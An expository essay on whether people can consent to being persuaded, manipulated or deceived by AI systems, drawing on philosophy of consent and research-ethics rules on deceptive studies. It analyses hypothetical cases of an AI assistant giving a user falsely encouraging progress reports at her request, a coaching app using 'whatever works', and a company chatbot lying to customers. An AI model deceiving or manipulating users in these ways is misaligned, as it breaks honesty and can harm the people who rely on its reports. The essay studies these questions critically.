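# Whether users can consent to being persuaded or deceived by an AI

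## Consent, persuasion, manipulation and deception

People sometimes ask others to influence their opinions or behavior, sometimes by methods that would be objectionable if they hadn't asked. A patient tells his doctor to lie to him if the news is bad. A volunteer joins a psychology experiment knowing that the researchers will mislead her about something. Artificial intelligence has made this kind of influence easier to get, since anyone can ask a chatbot to talk them out of an opinion or install an app that pushes them to form better habits. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point to widespread consumer demand for persuasive techniques in services such as weight management, where people willingly accept persuasion for their own purposes.

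Whether asking for influence makes it legitimate depends on what consent can do, and on what sort of influence the person has asked for.

### What consent does

In ordinary speech, consenting can mean just going along with something, but the ethical sense is narrower. Dougherty, in *Consent*, describes permissive consent as the kind that releases people from duties. A hairdresser has a duty not to cut a stranger's hair, for example, but that duty lapses when the stranger sits down and asks for a trim. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* says that competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, finds this power almost magical, since a nod is enough to remove a barrier to someone else's action. Philosophers also call this a waiver. The person sets aside a claim against someone for a given act or period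 but keeps the underlying right, so a customer who agrees to a trim today has not agreed to one next month.

Consent waives a claim, so asking to be influenced makes a moral difference only if the influence would otherwise have wronged the person. Nobody needs permission to tell a neighbour that it is raining, for example. Whether influencing people without their consent wrongs them is less settled than whether cutting their hair without consent does. Most philosophers who write on manipulation treat it as wrong at least some of the time, and many treat it as wrong unless something excuses it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein went further in 2025 and proposed a right against manipulation. Its applications include artificial intelligence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

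*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) lists five conditions of valid informed consent. The person must be capable of deciding autonomously, receive certain information, understand what she is agreeing to, decide voluntarily, and indicate her agreement in some way. The paper is about recruitment into medical studies, where the rules are stricter than in most of life, but the conditions also apply elsewhere in looser form.

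Consent must be voluntary to be valid. Dougherty (2019) imagines a customer who agrees to an avant-garde haircut because the hairdresser has threatened him with the scissors. The hairdresser still wrongs him by cutting his hair. Some threats, such as to splash someone's shoes, are too weak to invalidate consent. Mandava and Millum suggest that a threat invalidates consent roughly when the person has no reasonable alternative but to comply, so that we would no longer hold her responsible for what she does.

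Understanding is harder to define, because nobody can know everything about what they agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out three legal standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what the profession conventionally mentions, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values. Ignorance alone does not void consent. People can validly agree to join a drug trial when science has not yet discovered the drug's side effects, but a researcher's lie about known side effects can invalidate their consent. This difference is a problem for anyone who asks to be deceived, because the other party will know the facts they lack and withhold them.

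Consent also has a scope. A person agrees to an act under some description, which can be narrow (this examination, for this purpose) or very wide. Bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket permission for whatever the doctor thinks best. They prefer specific consent that the patient renews as treatment goes on, although no agreement can spell out every detail.

Consent can normally be withdrawn. Participants can leave a study at any point, and a patient's refusal of an operation counts even if she has agreed to it several times before. Some waivers of information can also be withdrawn, as when someone who says "spare me the details unless I ask" later asks. It is much less clear that someone who has asked to be misled can withdraw as easily, because she may not know when there is anything to ask about.

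### Kinds of influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. Rational persuasion does this by offering reasons and evidence. In one of Mandava and Millum's examples, Elizabeth wants Miguel to come on a ten-mile run, so she points out that his marathon is only a month away and that a long run would be good training. She tells him something true and connects it to a goal he already has, and he can consider it and still decide to stay at home.

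Coercion changes a person's options. When a robber holds a gun to Rebecca's head and demands her money or her life, she may reason perfectly well in handing over her wallet, but the robber has removed every decent alternative. An offer of twenty dollars to wash a car also changes what a person has reason to do, but it adds an option without removing any. For this reason, Mandava and Millum count offers, but not threats, as respectful.

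The traditional definition of deception, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. If Bill knows his bike's brakes are faulty but tells Anne it is in perfect shape, and she believes him, he has deceived her. If she doesn't believe him, he has lied to her but not deceived her. People can also deceive without lying. A man might truthfully tell a distrustful acquaintance that he is going to Pinsk, expecting the acquaintance to conclude that he is really going to Minsk. If the acquaintance does, the man has deceived him. Keeping people ignorant is not the same as causing them to be mistaken, but Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, cites the philosopher Thomas Carson for the view that withholding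 information can deceive where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it.

The traditional definition of deception requires an intention, which makes it hard to apply to software. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The choice of definition hardly matters when a company has designed a system to state falsehoods, or a user has instructed it to, because a person then intends the deception.

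Manipulation is the hardest of these ideas to define. A member of the Hare Krishna movement hands a passer-by a flower, says it is a gift, and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting the movement, but she feels bad about taking the flower and walking on, so she pays. She knows what the money is for and could leave, so there is no lie or threat. But the gift makes her feel an urge to reciprocate, which she would, on reflection, reject as a reason for giving.

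Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. On another account, manipulation bypasses reason, so its effect does not depend on how the person assesses reasons. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, as when a guilt trip produces more guilt than the situation merits. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls Noggle's account the most influential.

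All of these accounts have trouble with familiar cases. Nagging can be manipulative without being hidden. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs move smokers more by feeling than by argument, but it is not obvious that they manipulate anyone. One of Klenk's counterexamples to Noggle is a husband who says he will hurt himself unless his wife eats his cooking. He need not be trying to give her a faulty belief or an unfitting emotion. Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are negligent because they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person being influenced. An app that picks its messages purely by their measured effect on behaviour would fit that description fairly well, whatever its designers felt about their users.

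Scholars also disagree about how manipulation relates to deception. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Cohen argues that the two only partly overlap, and his examples of manipulation without deception are hard to dismiss. In one, a mother tries to sway a trivial decision that is none of her business by reproaching her daughter with the hardships of raising her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, but the manipulation still works. If Cohen is right, a person can consent to being manipulated and still be fully justified in complaining about a lie.

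Whether influence that someone has consented to counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Mandava and Millum define manipulation as non-coercive influence that disrespects a person's autonomy, which makes it wrong by definition. They explain that the Hare Krishna's method is wrong because such a manipulator makes the target's decision-making less rational "without his consent". On a definition of that kind, influence that someone has validly permitted may not be manipulation at all. On a neutral definition it is still manipulation, but the consent might cancel the wrong. Or it might only help to outweigh the wrong, in which case there would still be a reason to use a less manipulative method if one were available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation has a case that separates these two possibilities. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted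 to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. This seems justified, but it also seems that he should have preferred another method if there had been one. However, Tonya did not ask Irving to manipulate her, and if she had, it would be much less certain that he should have preferred another method.

### Four requests

Most of the literature on consent and manipulation runs in the other direction. It asks whether manipulation spoils a person's consent to something else, such as an operation or a clinical trial. Mandava and Millum conclude that deceiving people about what they are agreeing to makes their consent invalid, while playing on their motives, as the Hare Krishna does, may leave it valid. In the cases below, the influence is itself what the person agrees to. (Both problems can arise together, if an app manipulates its user into giving it permission to manipulate.)

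Suppose Ana believes in a conspiracy theory, suspects that she may be wrong, and asks a language model to argue her out of it. She has agreed to hear a one-sided case. She may not have needed to waive anything, since rational persuasion respects the listener. At most, she has given up the right to complain that the arguments are unwelcome. She remains free to keep her belief after hearing them. She has not agreed to ridicule, invented evidence, or attempts to change her other opinions during the conversation. Her request involves no deception. If the model cites a study that does not exist, but believes that it does (so far as it has beliefs), it misleads her without deceiving her in the traditional sense, and she has not agreed to that either.

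Ben tells a coaching app to use whatever works to make him exercise. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a human fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body, to show how hard it is in practice to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. Ben seems to have agreed to both, and he has certainly agreed to more than argument. But "whatever works" literally permits probably much more than he had in mind. It would allow a false message that his friends have all been out running this morning, for example. Ben may never have considered that, and if the test is what he understood himself to be permitting, the app should not assume that he did. He has plainly not agreed to influence for some other end, such as keeping him subscribed. Nor has he said what should happen on an evening when he tells the app to leave him alone.

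Chloe is working on a long, discouraging project and asks an AI assistant to deceive her now and then with falsely encouraging progress reports. The nearest medical case is a patient who asks a physician to lie to him if his prognosis is hopeless, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent lists among the unsettled questions about waivers. Chloe knows that the falsehoods will be about her progress and will be encouraging, but she cannot know which reports are false, because a report she recognizes as false will not deceive her. She has not agreed to false discouragement or to falsehoods about anything else. The arrangement also makes the true reports less useful to her, since any good news might be false.

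Dev joins a study after the researchers tell him that some of what he hears will be false. This is authorized deception, in which participants agree in advance that some information will be false or withheld. In many psychology experiments participants get no such warning. The encyclopedia entry mentions studies that begin while the participant is still waiting in the corridor for what she thinks is a different experiment. If Dev comes to believe one of the falsehoods, his study involves deception, just as Chloe's arrangement does. But Chloe wrote her own terms and expects to benefit from them, whereas Dev accepted someone else's terms for the sake of research that may do nothing for him, and he does not know what he will be misled about. He has not given up his freedom to leave or agreed to lies about the risks of taking part. Mandava and Millum consider such lies impermissible, and they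 say that deception about a study's methods or purpose is still debated.

### Four views

Philosophers and research ethicists have given, or could give, four answers to requests like these. The first is that nobody can consent to being deceived, because the deceiver has to hide part of what the other person would need to understand in order to consent. The second is that people can give second-order consent, which means agreeing in advance to be deceived within stated bounds without knowing what the deception will be. The third is that manipulation is wrong because it is concealed, so influence whose methods are disclosed is not manipulation and needs no permission. The fourth is that people have a right against manipulation which they can waive, but only within limits and only if they can later reclaim it.

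## The view that no one can consent to being deceived

The argument that nobody can consent to being deceived starts from an example by the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. A man who needs money promises to repay a loan, knowing he never will. Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this, and that the borrower breaks the principle that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Kant never spells out why assent is impossible, but Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard did in the mid-1980s. If their explanation is right, it rules out Chloe's request for falsely encouraging progress reports as well as the borrower's false promise.

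### Why the lender cannot agree

In *Between consenting adults* (1985), O'Neill argues that people's agreement to what we are doing doesn't settle whether we are using them, because what they agree to may leave out what matters morally about a proposal. For instance, a lender may agree to a loan without knowing that the borrower doesn't intend to repay it. O'Neill asks instead whether people can consent or refuse. In *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, she says that to use someone as a mere means is to involve them in a scheme to which they could not in principle consent.

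Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes literally the claim that a lender cannot assent to a false promise. He can't assent because he doesn't know that the promise is false, and it doesn't matter whether he would mind. Similarly, a thief who steals something its owner was about to give him has still used the owner, even if the owner isn't annoyed.

Korsgaard also considers a harder case, in which the lender knows the promise is false but hands over the money anyway because she wants the borrower to have it. If the lender tells him to forget the promise and take the money, she is giving him a handout. If she keeps quiet about what she knows, she is only pretending to accept his promise. Either way, she agrees to part with the money but doesn't accept a false promise, because her knowledge changes what the transaction is.

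Korsgaard concludes that people can assent to something only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. She therefore tests a plan by asking whether you could really be doing what you planned if the other person knew what you were trying to do and could stop you. If you could not, nobody can assent to the plan.

Applied to Bill's lie to Anne about his bike's faulty brakes, the argument runs as follows:

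1. Anne validly consents to what Bill is doing only if she knows what he is doing.
2. Bill is trying to make her believe that faulty brakes are sound.
3. To know this, Anne must know that the brakes are faulty.
4. If she knows that the brakes are faulty, she will not believe Bill when he says they are sound.
5. So either Anne has not validly consented, or Bill has not deceived her.

The argument doesn't depend on Bill's motives, so it applies to kind lies as much as to selfish ones. Korsgaard discusses a philanthropist who looks for suitable people to give his money to by pretending to take a survey. His purpose is generous, but she still calls his method tricky and underhanded. She objects that a deceiver treats another person's reasoning like a machine and looks for the lever that will produce the right output. She thinks people do a little of this whenever they embellish a story, or choose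 what to emphasize, to be sure of getting the reaction they want.

Korsgaard thinks some lies are permissible, but never because the other person consented to them. If a murderer hides his intentions and asks at your door whether your friend is at home, she thinks you may lie to him because his own deception has left him morally unprotected. Chloe's assistant would need a justification other than her consent, and it can't use the one about the murderer, because Chloe hasn't tried to deceive anyone.

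In *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), Derek Parfit says that O'Neill and Korsgaard have misunderstood what it means for consent to be possible. He points out that most of us would vote for a law that coerces everyone, ourselves included, into paying taxes. So people can rationally consent to coercion, and he says the same of deception. Parfit asks whether people could have good enough reasons to agree, whereas Korsgaard asks whether they get the chance to.

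Parfit's voter resembles Chloe, because both approve a general arrangement in advance and then live under it. But the voter knows what the tax office is doing while it taxes him, so the example shows that people can agree to have their choices overridden, but not that they can agree to be lied to and then believe the lie.

### Sherwood's argument from negotiation

Charles Sherwood reaches a similar conclusion in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021) by considering whole conversations. He is responding to some writers on business ethics who say that negotiators, like poker players, tacitly agree that they may lie to each other. In his example, Zach sells machines for packaging medicines, and Abe wants a discount. Zach says that other customers are interested and that his boss will not allow discounts. In fact nobody else has enquired, and his boss has told him to sell the machine for almost nothing. They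 settle on 20 percent off.

Sherwood argues that if Abe had really agreed to be lied to, saying so aloud should make no difference. But then Zach would have to add that everything he has just said may or may not be true, and Abe would learn nothing from it. Sherwood compares this to what other writers call a "babbling equilibrium", in which people keep talking but nobody has any reason to listen.

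Restricting the permission to one topic doesn't help much. If a used-car salesman is allowed to lie about the air conditioning but not about the brakes, he and his customer can usefully discuss the brakes, but there is no point in discussing the air conditioning. Sherwood infers that Zach has no such agreement with Abe, because Zach hopes that Abe will at least partly believe him, and a real agreement would destroy that hope.

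Sherwood's second argument is that many negotiators have not agreed to be lied to. A naive teenager buying a used car hasn't, and expecting a lie is not the same as consenting to it, just as people who commute through a dangerous neighbourhood don't consent to being mugged. This is convincing about car buyers, but Chloe explicitly asked to be deceived. Sherwood's moral conclusion doesn't apply to her, because he defines a lie as a false assertion that the speaker intends to deceive and disadvantage someone, and he deliberately excludes misleading statements meant to benefit the listener. His worry about empty conversation does apply, since Chloe would learn nothing about her progress from an assistant that had permission to say anything about it.

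### A lie somewhere in the set

Alan Strudler replied to the Kantian argument and to Sherwood's claim that agreed lies would empty a conversation. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, grants that permission for one particular lie defeats itself. If it is raining and I ask whether I may lie to you about the rain, you won't believe me when I tell you that it's dry. (If you are certain that I will lie, you can even work out that it's raining, because a lie about a yes-or-no question gives away the answer.)

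But suppose I ask permission to tell you one lie in the next five minutes, during which I will say quite a lot. You can agree to this. You will know that one of my statements is a lie but not which one, so I can still deceive you.

A parlour game called Liar, Liar works this way. Players tell each other false things about their own lives, intending to deceive, and score points when they succeed. Anyone who understands the rules and sits down to play has invited the other players to lie. A player who complained halfway through that he had never agreed to this would sound absurd. (Role-play and fiction are different, because nobody is trying to make anyone believe the false statements.)

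Strudler replies that Anne can know what she is agreeing to without knowing about the brakes. She might know that one of Bill's twenty claims about the bike will be false, and agree to that. A Kantian would find it hard to insist on more detail, since O'Neill, herself a Kantian, says in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that complete, wholly specific consent is "an illusion". For example, a patient who agrees to an operation doesn't separately agree to each stitch.

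In *An unreasonable assumption*, Sherwood (2025) was not persuaded. If some statements in a negotiation may be lies, he says, then any of them may be. The listener can't rely on any of them, and so again learns nothing from the conversation.

### How many lies Chloe's reports can carry

A statement that might be false can still carry information, but in the rejoinder Sherwood treats it as if it carried none. Suppose Chloe asks her assistant 20 yes-or-no questions about her project, and before each answer she thinks yes and no are equally likely. The assistant picks one of the 20 answers at random and reverses it. Each answer then has a 19 in 20 chance of being true, so she can be 95% confident in it. The false answer looks like all the others, so the lie succeeds in making her 95% confident in that one too.

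If the assistant reverses 10 of the 20 answers at random, each answer Chloe gets has a 50% chance of being true. She already thought the odds were 50% before she asked, so she learns nothing from any single answer.

A fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If a share *q* of the reports is false, each report carries 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*) bits.

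| False reports out of 20 | Chance that a given report is true | Information per report (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0% | 1.00 |

If all 20 reports are false and Chloe knows it, she can reverse each one and recover the truth. Permission to lie about the rain fails for the same reason. Permission to lie half the time fails because she has no reason to listen. A wide range of permissions between these extremes would leave the reports useful and the lies effective, and one lie in 20 is well within that range. Zach's imagined disclaimer is much closer to permission to lie half the time, because it sets no limit on how much he may lie and he would want to say that other customers were interested whether or not they were.

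However, Chloe asked for encouraging lies, not random ones, and this makes the arrangement more fragile. If the assistant only turns bad news into good news, every discouraging report is true and only the encouraging ones are in doubt. Suppose she knows that exactly one of the 20 reports is a lie. If she counts 11 encouraging reports, each has a 10 in 11 chance of being true, or about 91%. If she counts two, each is as likely to be false as true. If there is only one, she knows it was the lie. The arrangement works worst when the project is going badly, which is presumably when she most wanted encouragement.

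### Assuming the risk of lies

Even if people can consent to lies, they may not often do so, and Strudler doubts that negotiators have. Someone desperate for a lift might ask Marcello to drive her, knowing that he sometimes drives drunk and hoping that he is sober today. If he is drunk and crashes, she can still complain, because she agreed to the drive but not to every bad thing that might come with it.

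Strudler instead defends some lies in negotiation by appealing to assumption of risk, a legal idea. A person assumes a risk when she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair for her to bear it. If the harm then occurs, she normally has no grounds for complaint. Assuming a risk doesn't require communicating anything, whereas Strudler holds that people consent only if they intend to convey their consent. Someone who secretly climbs a fence marked with a warning about dangerous animals may have assumed the risk of an attack, but she has not consented to one.

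His main example is Paolo, a puritan who disapproves of lying at poker. Before a game, Paolo tells the other players that they must not lie to him and that he does not consent to it. They laugh, and he plays anyway. He hasn't consented, but it still seems acceptable to bluff him. He knows that poker players bluff, and it would be unfair to make everyone else change their game to suit him.

The fairness condition exists because people can knowingly run a risk that someone else should have removed. For example, Ida, a factory worker, disables a flimsy safety device on a dangerous machine and injures herself. Courts have refused to hold such workers responsible, saying that the manufacturer should have made a better device. Strudler finds this reasonable, but he would think differently if management had gone to great lengths to protect Ida and she had deviously got around the safeguards.

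In negotiation, he thinks it is usually fair to lie about a reservation price, the worst price a party would accept, because both sides can protect themselves in the same way. He thinks it is unfair to lie to a customer who doesn't know this custom, or to lie about the goods.

Sherwood answers that negotiators often have the risk imposed on them. Many managers have to negotiate as part of their jobs, and a couple buying their first home can't just decline to take part, as Paolo could have. He allows that tourists in a bazaar may assume the risk of lies about prices, since almost all of them know the custom and none of them need the goods. This seems right, but Sherwood is only disputing which markets meet Strudler's own conditions.

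Chloe's case doesn't depend on assumption of risk, because she asked for the lies. The idea matters more for people who didn't ask. Suppose a colleague plans his work around Chloe's reports. He hasn't consented to anything, and unless somebody tells him about the arrangement, he hasn't knowingly taken a risk either. Sherwood makes a similar point about Zach and Abe: if Abe overpays for the machine, patients may pay more for their medicines, even though they took no part in the negotiation. A company whose chatbot lied to its customers might argue that everyone knows chatbots get things wrong. On Strudler's account, the company would also have to show that it was fair to leave its customers with that risk, which would be difficult if it could easily have prevented the lies.

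### Withdrawing permission

Chloe can know the terms of her arrangement, including how often the assistant will lie and what about. She also shares its purpose and chose it. Korsgaard's objection is that the lender does not choose what his money is for, because he thinks he is making a loan when he is really making a gift. If the assistant manipulates Chloe, it does so at her request and in ways she showed it. So the Kantian argument does not prove that no one can consent to an arrangement like hers.

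The view still holds for each individual lie. O'Neill notes that consent is an attitude to a proposition, so consenting to one proposition doesn't automatically mean consenting to another. Chloe has agreed to some encouraging report being false, but not to Thursday's being false. If she agreed to that, she would know the report was false and it couldn't deceive her. Defenders of second-order consent, which some researchers ask of volunteers before deceiving them, reply that agreeing to the arrangement is enough.

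Korsgaard's other condition, some power over the proceedings, is harder for Chloe to meet. A customer who changes his mind about a haircut can see that the barber is about to cut and tell him to stop. Chloe can cancel the whole arrangement at any time, but she can't tell when the assistant is using her permission, so she can't withdraw it at that moment.

Suppose she has a job offer that expires on Friday, and on Thursday the assistant falsely tells her that her prototype has passed its tests. She turns down the job. She might well have wanted the truth that day, but nothing about the report prompted her to ask for it. If she did ask whether the report was one of the lies, the assistant would have to admit it, lie again, or refuse to answer. Refusing would reveal the lie unless the assistant also refused when its reports were true.

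Consent can be valid even if the person can't withdraw it at the crucial moment. A patient under general anaesthetic can't tell the surgeon to stop, but nobody thinks the surgeon lacks her permission. However, she knows when the operation will begin and can back out until then, and the surgeon doesn't rely on her ignorance to remove her appendix. She also makes no decisions while unconscious, whereas Chloe goes on making them, and some will depend on the false report. If the report only gets Chloe through a discouraging afternoon, she has lost very little by being unable to object. If she loses the job because of it, her earlier permission is a much weaker answer to her complaint.

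## The view that people can authorize deception in advance

Volunteers who know what an experiment is about sometimes don't react naturally, so psychologists and medical researchers have had to think harder than most people about whether anyone can consent to deception. Their main proposal is second-order consent, which Dev gave when he joined a study after the researchers warned him that some of what he heard would be false.

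### Wendler's proposal

David Wendler's *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* (1996) proposed second-order consent for studies that deceive people for the good of science and not for their own good. (Chloe's falsely encouraging progress reports are therefore outside its scope, although much of the reasoning applies to them.)

Wendler started from the American Psychological Association's 1992 ethics code. The code allowed researchers to deceive participants if the study was valuable enough, if no equally effective honest method was feasible, if they hid nothing significant that would affect people's willingness to take part, and if they explained the deception afterwards. Researchers didn't have to warn participants beforehand. In effect, they had to weigh the harm to participants against the benefit to other people, and Wendler doubted that anyone could do this.

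One of Wendler's examples is a 1989 study by Fleming, who wanted accurate answers about drinking. Fleming mixed questions about alcohol with others about smoking, weight, exercise and drug use, and called it a general health questionnaire. Afterwards he told the participants the truth. A third of them were upset, but two-thirds of those said they would take part in such research again, and Fleming concluded that the deception was acceptable. Wendler points out that, by the same figures, one participant in nine was upset enough to refuse. He also suspects that people understate how much a deception hurt them, because they dislike seeing themselves as victims. And if researchers can measure the harm only by asking afterwards, they can't know whether a deceptive study is acceptable until they have run it.

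Fleming's deception was about as mild as deception gets, so Wendler infers that some people mind deception itself. That makes deception one of the risks of taking part, and researchers normally have to tell people about risks. Wendler's model consent form therefore says that the researchers have intentionally misdescribed some details of the study, that they will explain these at the end, and that anyone who dislikes this is free to decline. He also wrote a milder version for studies that mislead people by leaving things out. Ordinary placebo trials already come close to this version without deceiving anyone, because participants know that they may get either the drug or a dummy pill and that nobody will tell them which.

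Wendler expects the warning to let people who hate deception stay away and to give people with unusual objections a reason to mention them. In Don Cherek's experiments on aggression, participants earned points at a computer and could retaliate when another player stole some. The other player was actually a program that deducted points. A person with a religious objection to computer games had no reason to mention it, because Cherek had said that she was playing against someone. The warning would also help honest researchers. If every deceptive study carried one, patients in a cancer trial without it could be more confident that nobody was lying to them.

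Wendler also thinks that the participant's consent, rather than the benefit to others, would justify deceiving her. This is only partly true of his own proposal, which still requires a study to be valuable enough to justify the deception.

### The balanced placebo design

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) calls this idea authorized deception and applies it to experiments that can hardly avoid deceiving participants. A placebo is an inert treatment, such as a sugar pill, and much of its effect seems to come from what people expect it to do. To find out how much of a real drug's effect comes from expectation, researchers need to vary what people believe they are taking separately from what they take. The balanced placebo design does this with four groups, and the researchers deceive two of them.

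| What the researchers say | Participant gets the drug | Participant gets a placebo |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the drug" | True | False |
| "This is a placebo" | False | True |

Comparing the two columns shows the drug's effect on people with the same belief, while comparing the two rows shows the effect of belief on people who took the same substance. If the drug makes a bigger difference in the top row than in the bottom one, belief strengthens its effect. An ordinary trial can't separate these effects because it tells everyone the same thing. Researchers have used the balanced design to test alcohol, caffeine, nicotine and other substances on healthy volunteers, but Miller and colleagues knew of no trial that had used it on patients.

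A team that used the design to study the stimulant dexamfetamine told participants that some information "may be inaccurate". Miller and colleagues consider this an understatement, because the researchers planned to lie to two of the four groups. Miller and colleagues' own form states that the investigators have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study because they can't get valid results otherwise. It also states that participants will get an explanation at the end, and that an independent ethics committee has checked the description of the major risks and benefits. Wendler left out any such assurance in 1996 because he feared it would make people worry about risks that didn't exist.

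In other placebo studies, the consent form is part of the deception. *Nocebo effects in visceral pain* describes an experiment in which some participants consent to a placebo-controlled study of naloxone, after suggestions that the drug may increase their pain. All of them get salt water, so they have agreed to a different study from the one being run.

Even a form like the one Miller and colleagues wrote has to be vaguer than the design it describes. If the four groups are equal in size, half of what the researchers say about the pills is false. Participants who knew this would learn nothing from what they were told, just as Chloe would learn nothing from reports that were false half the time. Whether they heard "this is the drug" or "this is a placebo", they would think the two equally likely, and the researchers would have no difference in belief to study.

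Instead of giving the vague warning, researchers could describe the groups openly if they lied to a smaller share of participants. If they lied to one in ten, the others' experience wouldn't change and everyone could be 90% confident in what they heard. But the two deceived groups would then be very small. Assuming that responses vary equally in all four groups, the researchers would need about 556 participants to match the precision of 200 divided equally among the groups.

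### Conditions and rules

Wendler's conditions resemble those American universities set for their researchers. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* allows a deceptive study only if it is valuable, it carries no more than minimal risk, and no honest method would work. It also says researchers shouldn't deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* requires a debriefing that covers what the study was really about, how the researchers deceived the participant, and why.

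The Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on research with human participants, makes second-order consent a condition of one exemption. The 2018 revision added this exemption for studies of "benign behavioral interventions", such as having people play an online game or solve puzzles in a noisy room (University of Arizona, 2022). Participants must be adults, and the intervention must be brief, harmless and painless. Under 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), a study that deceives people about its nature or purposes qualifies only if they authorize the deception in advance, by agreeing to take part after researchers tell them that they will be unaware of these things or misled about them.

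Studies outside the exemption go to an institutional review board, the committee that checks research at a university or hospital. The board can waive parts of informed consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. It doesn't have to require a warning about deception. Oddly, this means a researcher who misleads students about a harmless puzzle has to warn them to use the exemption, while a colleague with a more troubling study can ask the board for permission to deceive people without warning them.

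The American Psychological Association's standard on deception doesn't require a warning either. Under the 2017 text, psychologists must not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. The standard no longer includes the 1992 condition on deception about anything that would affect people's willingness to take part, which Wendler wanted to strengthen.

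| | Warning beforehand | Main limit on the deception | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler's proposal | Required | Nothing that would affect willingness to take part | Required |
| Common Rule exemption | Required | Only brief, harmless interventions with adults | Not required |
| Common Rule waiver | Not required | Minimal risk, no adverse effect on rights and welfare | When appropriate |
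| Psychologists' code (2017) | Not required | No physical pain or severe distress | Required |

If Chloe adopted Wendler's limit, her assistant could exaggerate how well a dull afternoon had gone, but it could not falsely tell her that her prototype had passed its tests while she was deciding whether to take another job.

### How much a participant has to understand

Critics object that Dev's consent isn't informed, because he doesn't know what the researchers are hiding from him. Wendler replies that researchers leave out many details of any study, and that the test is whether a detail matters to the person's decision to enrol. He applies the same test to details that researchers misdescribe. He thinks that if Cherek's participants wouldn't have cared whether they were playing against a person or a program, their false belief damaged their consent no more than ignorance would have.

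Other philosophers think that valid consent requires much less understanding than people usually suppose. According to Bromwich and Millum, most regulations and scholars assume that researchers have to disclose information because participants have to understand all of it. But surveys around the world have found that many apparently competent people in clinical trials don't understand key aspects of what researchers told them. If the usual assumption were right, these people's consent would not be valid, so Bromwich and Millum conclude that the assumption is wrong. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people need to understand only that they are giving permission, how to give or refuse it, and what they are permitting.

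Dev seems to meet this standard. He knows that the researchers want his permission to mislead him during a study and that he can say no. However, the argument is of limited help to him because it is about people who fail to take in what they hear. A patient who daydreams through a list of side effects may still have consented to a trial, but lying to her about them can invalidate her consent. So a low standard of understanding doesn't settle which falsehoods are acceptable. That still depends on whether the hidden fact would have mattered to the participant, which researchers usually have to guess.

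Sometimes the guess is risky. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* reports a bystander experiment in which participants thought they were helping to assess a studio as a venue for campus parties, while actors there played out cues of a sexual assault. A survivor of sexual assault might well refuse to join such a study, but a general notice that "some details" were false would give her no reason to refuse. Wendler suggests that researchers could say which part of a study they have misdescribed, such as its purpose or one of its procedures. In this case they would probably also have to say that the study concerned sexual assault, even if that made some participants suspicious.

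### The right not to be deceived

Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, argues that people have a right not to be deceived. This right rests on their interest in being in touch with reality and their claim that others not interfere with that interest without good reason. The right isn't absolute, and someone who lies to save a life need not be dishonest. But Um thinks honest researchers take the right seriously when they plan a study, and that they can't do so by planning to make up for the deception later.

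Paying participants extra can offset a harm, but it doesn't cancel the wrong of deceiving them. The payment may even be insulting if the researcher intended the wrong all along. An apology is insincere if the researcher would deceive people again in the next study. Thanking participants is also inappropriate, as it would be for a thief to thank the person he robbed, because they had no chance to refuse.

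Um's criticism of debriefing is more important, because nearly every set of rules relies on debriefing. He agrees that it can correct false beliefs, ease distress and make researchers answer for what they did. Participants can also take back their data. But they can't take back their participation, and nobody can consent to something that has already happened. Um compares this to taking someone's money without permission, which is stealing rather than borrowing, even if the owner later forgives the thief.

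He also objects to the usual rule about willingness to take part. Suppose a participant learns what the researchers hid and says that she would never have joined if she had known. The researchers can't answer her by saying that most people wouldn't have minded. Even if she wouldn't have minded, they would still have made the decision for her. Similarly, a landlord who reads a tenant's letters violates the tenant's rights even if the tenant never finds out.

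These objections are all to deceiving people without asking them, so they support Wendler's warning more than they undermine it. Um himself calls authorized deception promising in *How to Save Honesty in Human Subject Research* (2024), a summary of his paper for the American Philosophical Association's blog. His remaining objection is that participants may not know enough about the deception they are agreeing to, and he offers two remedies.

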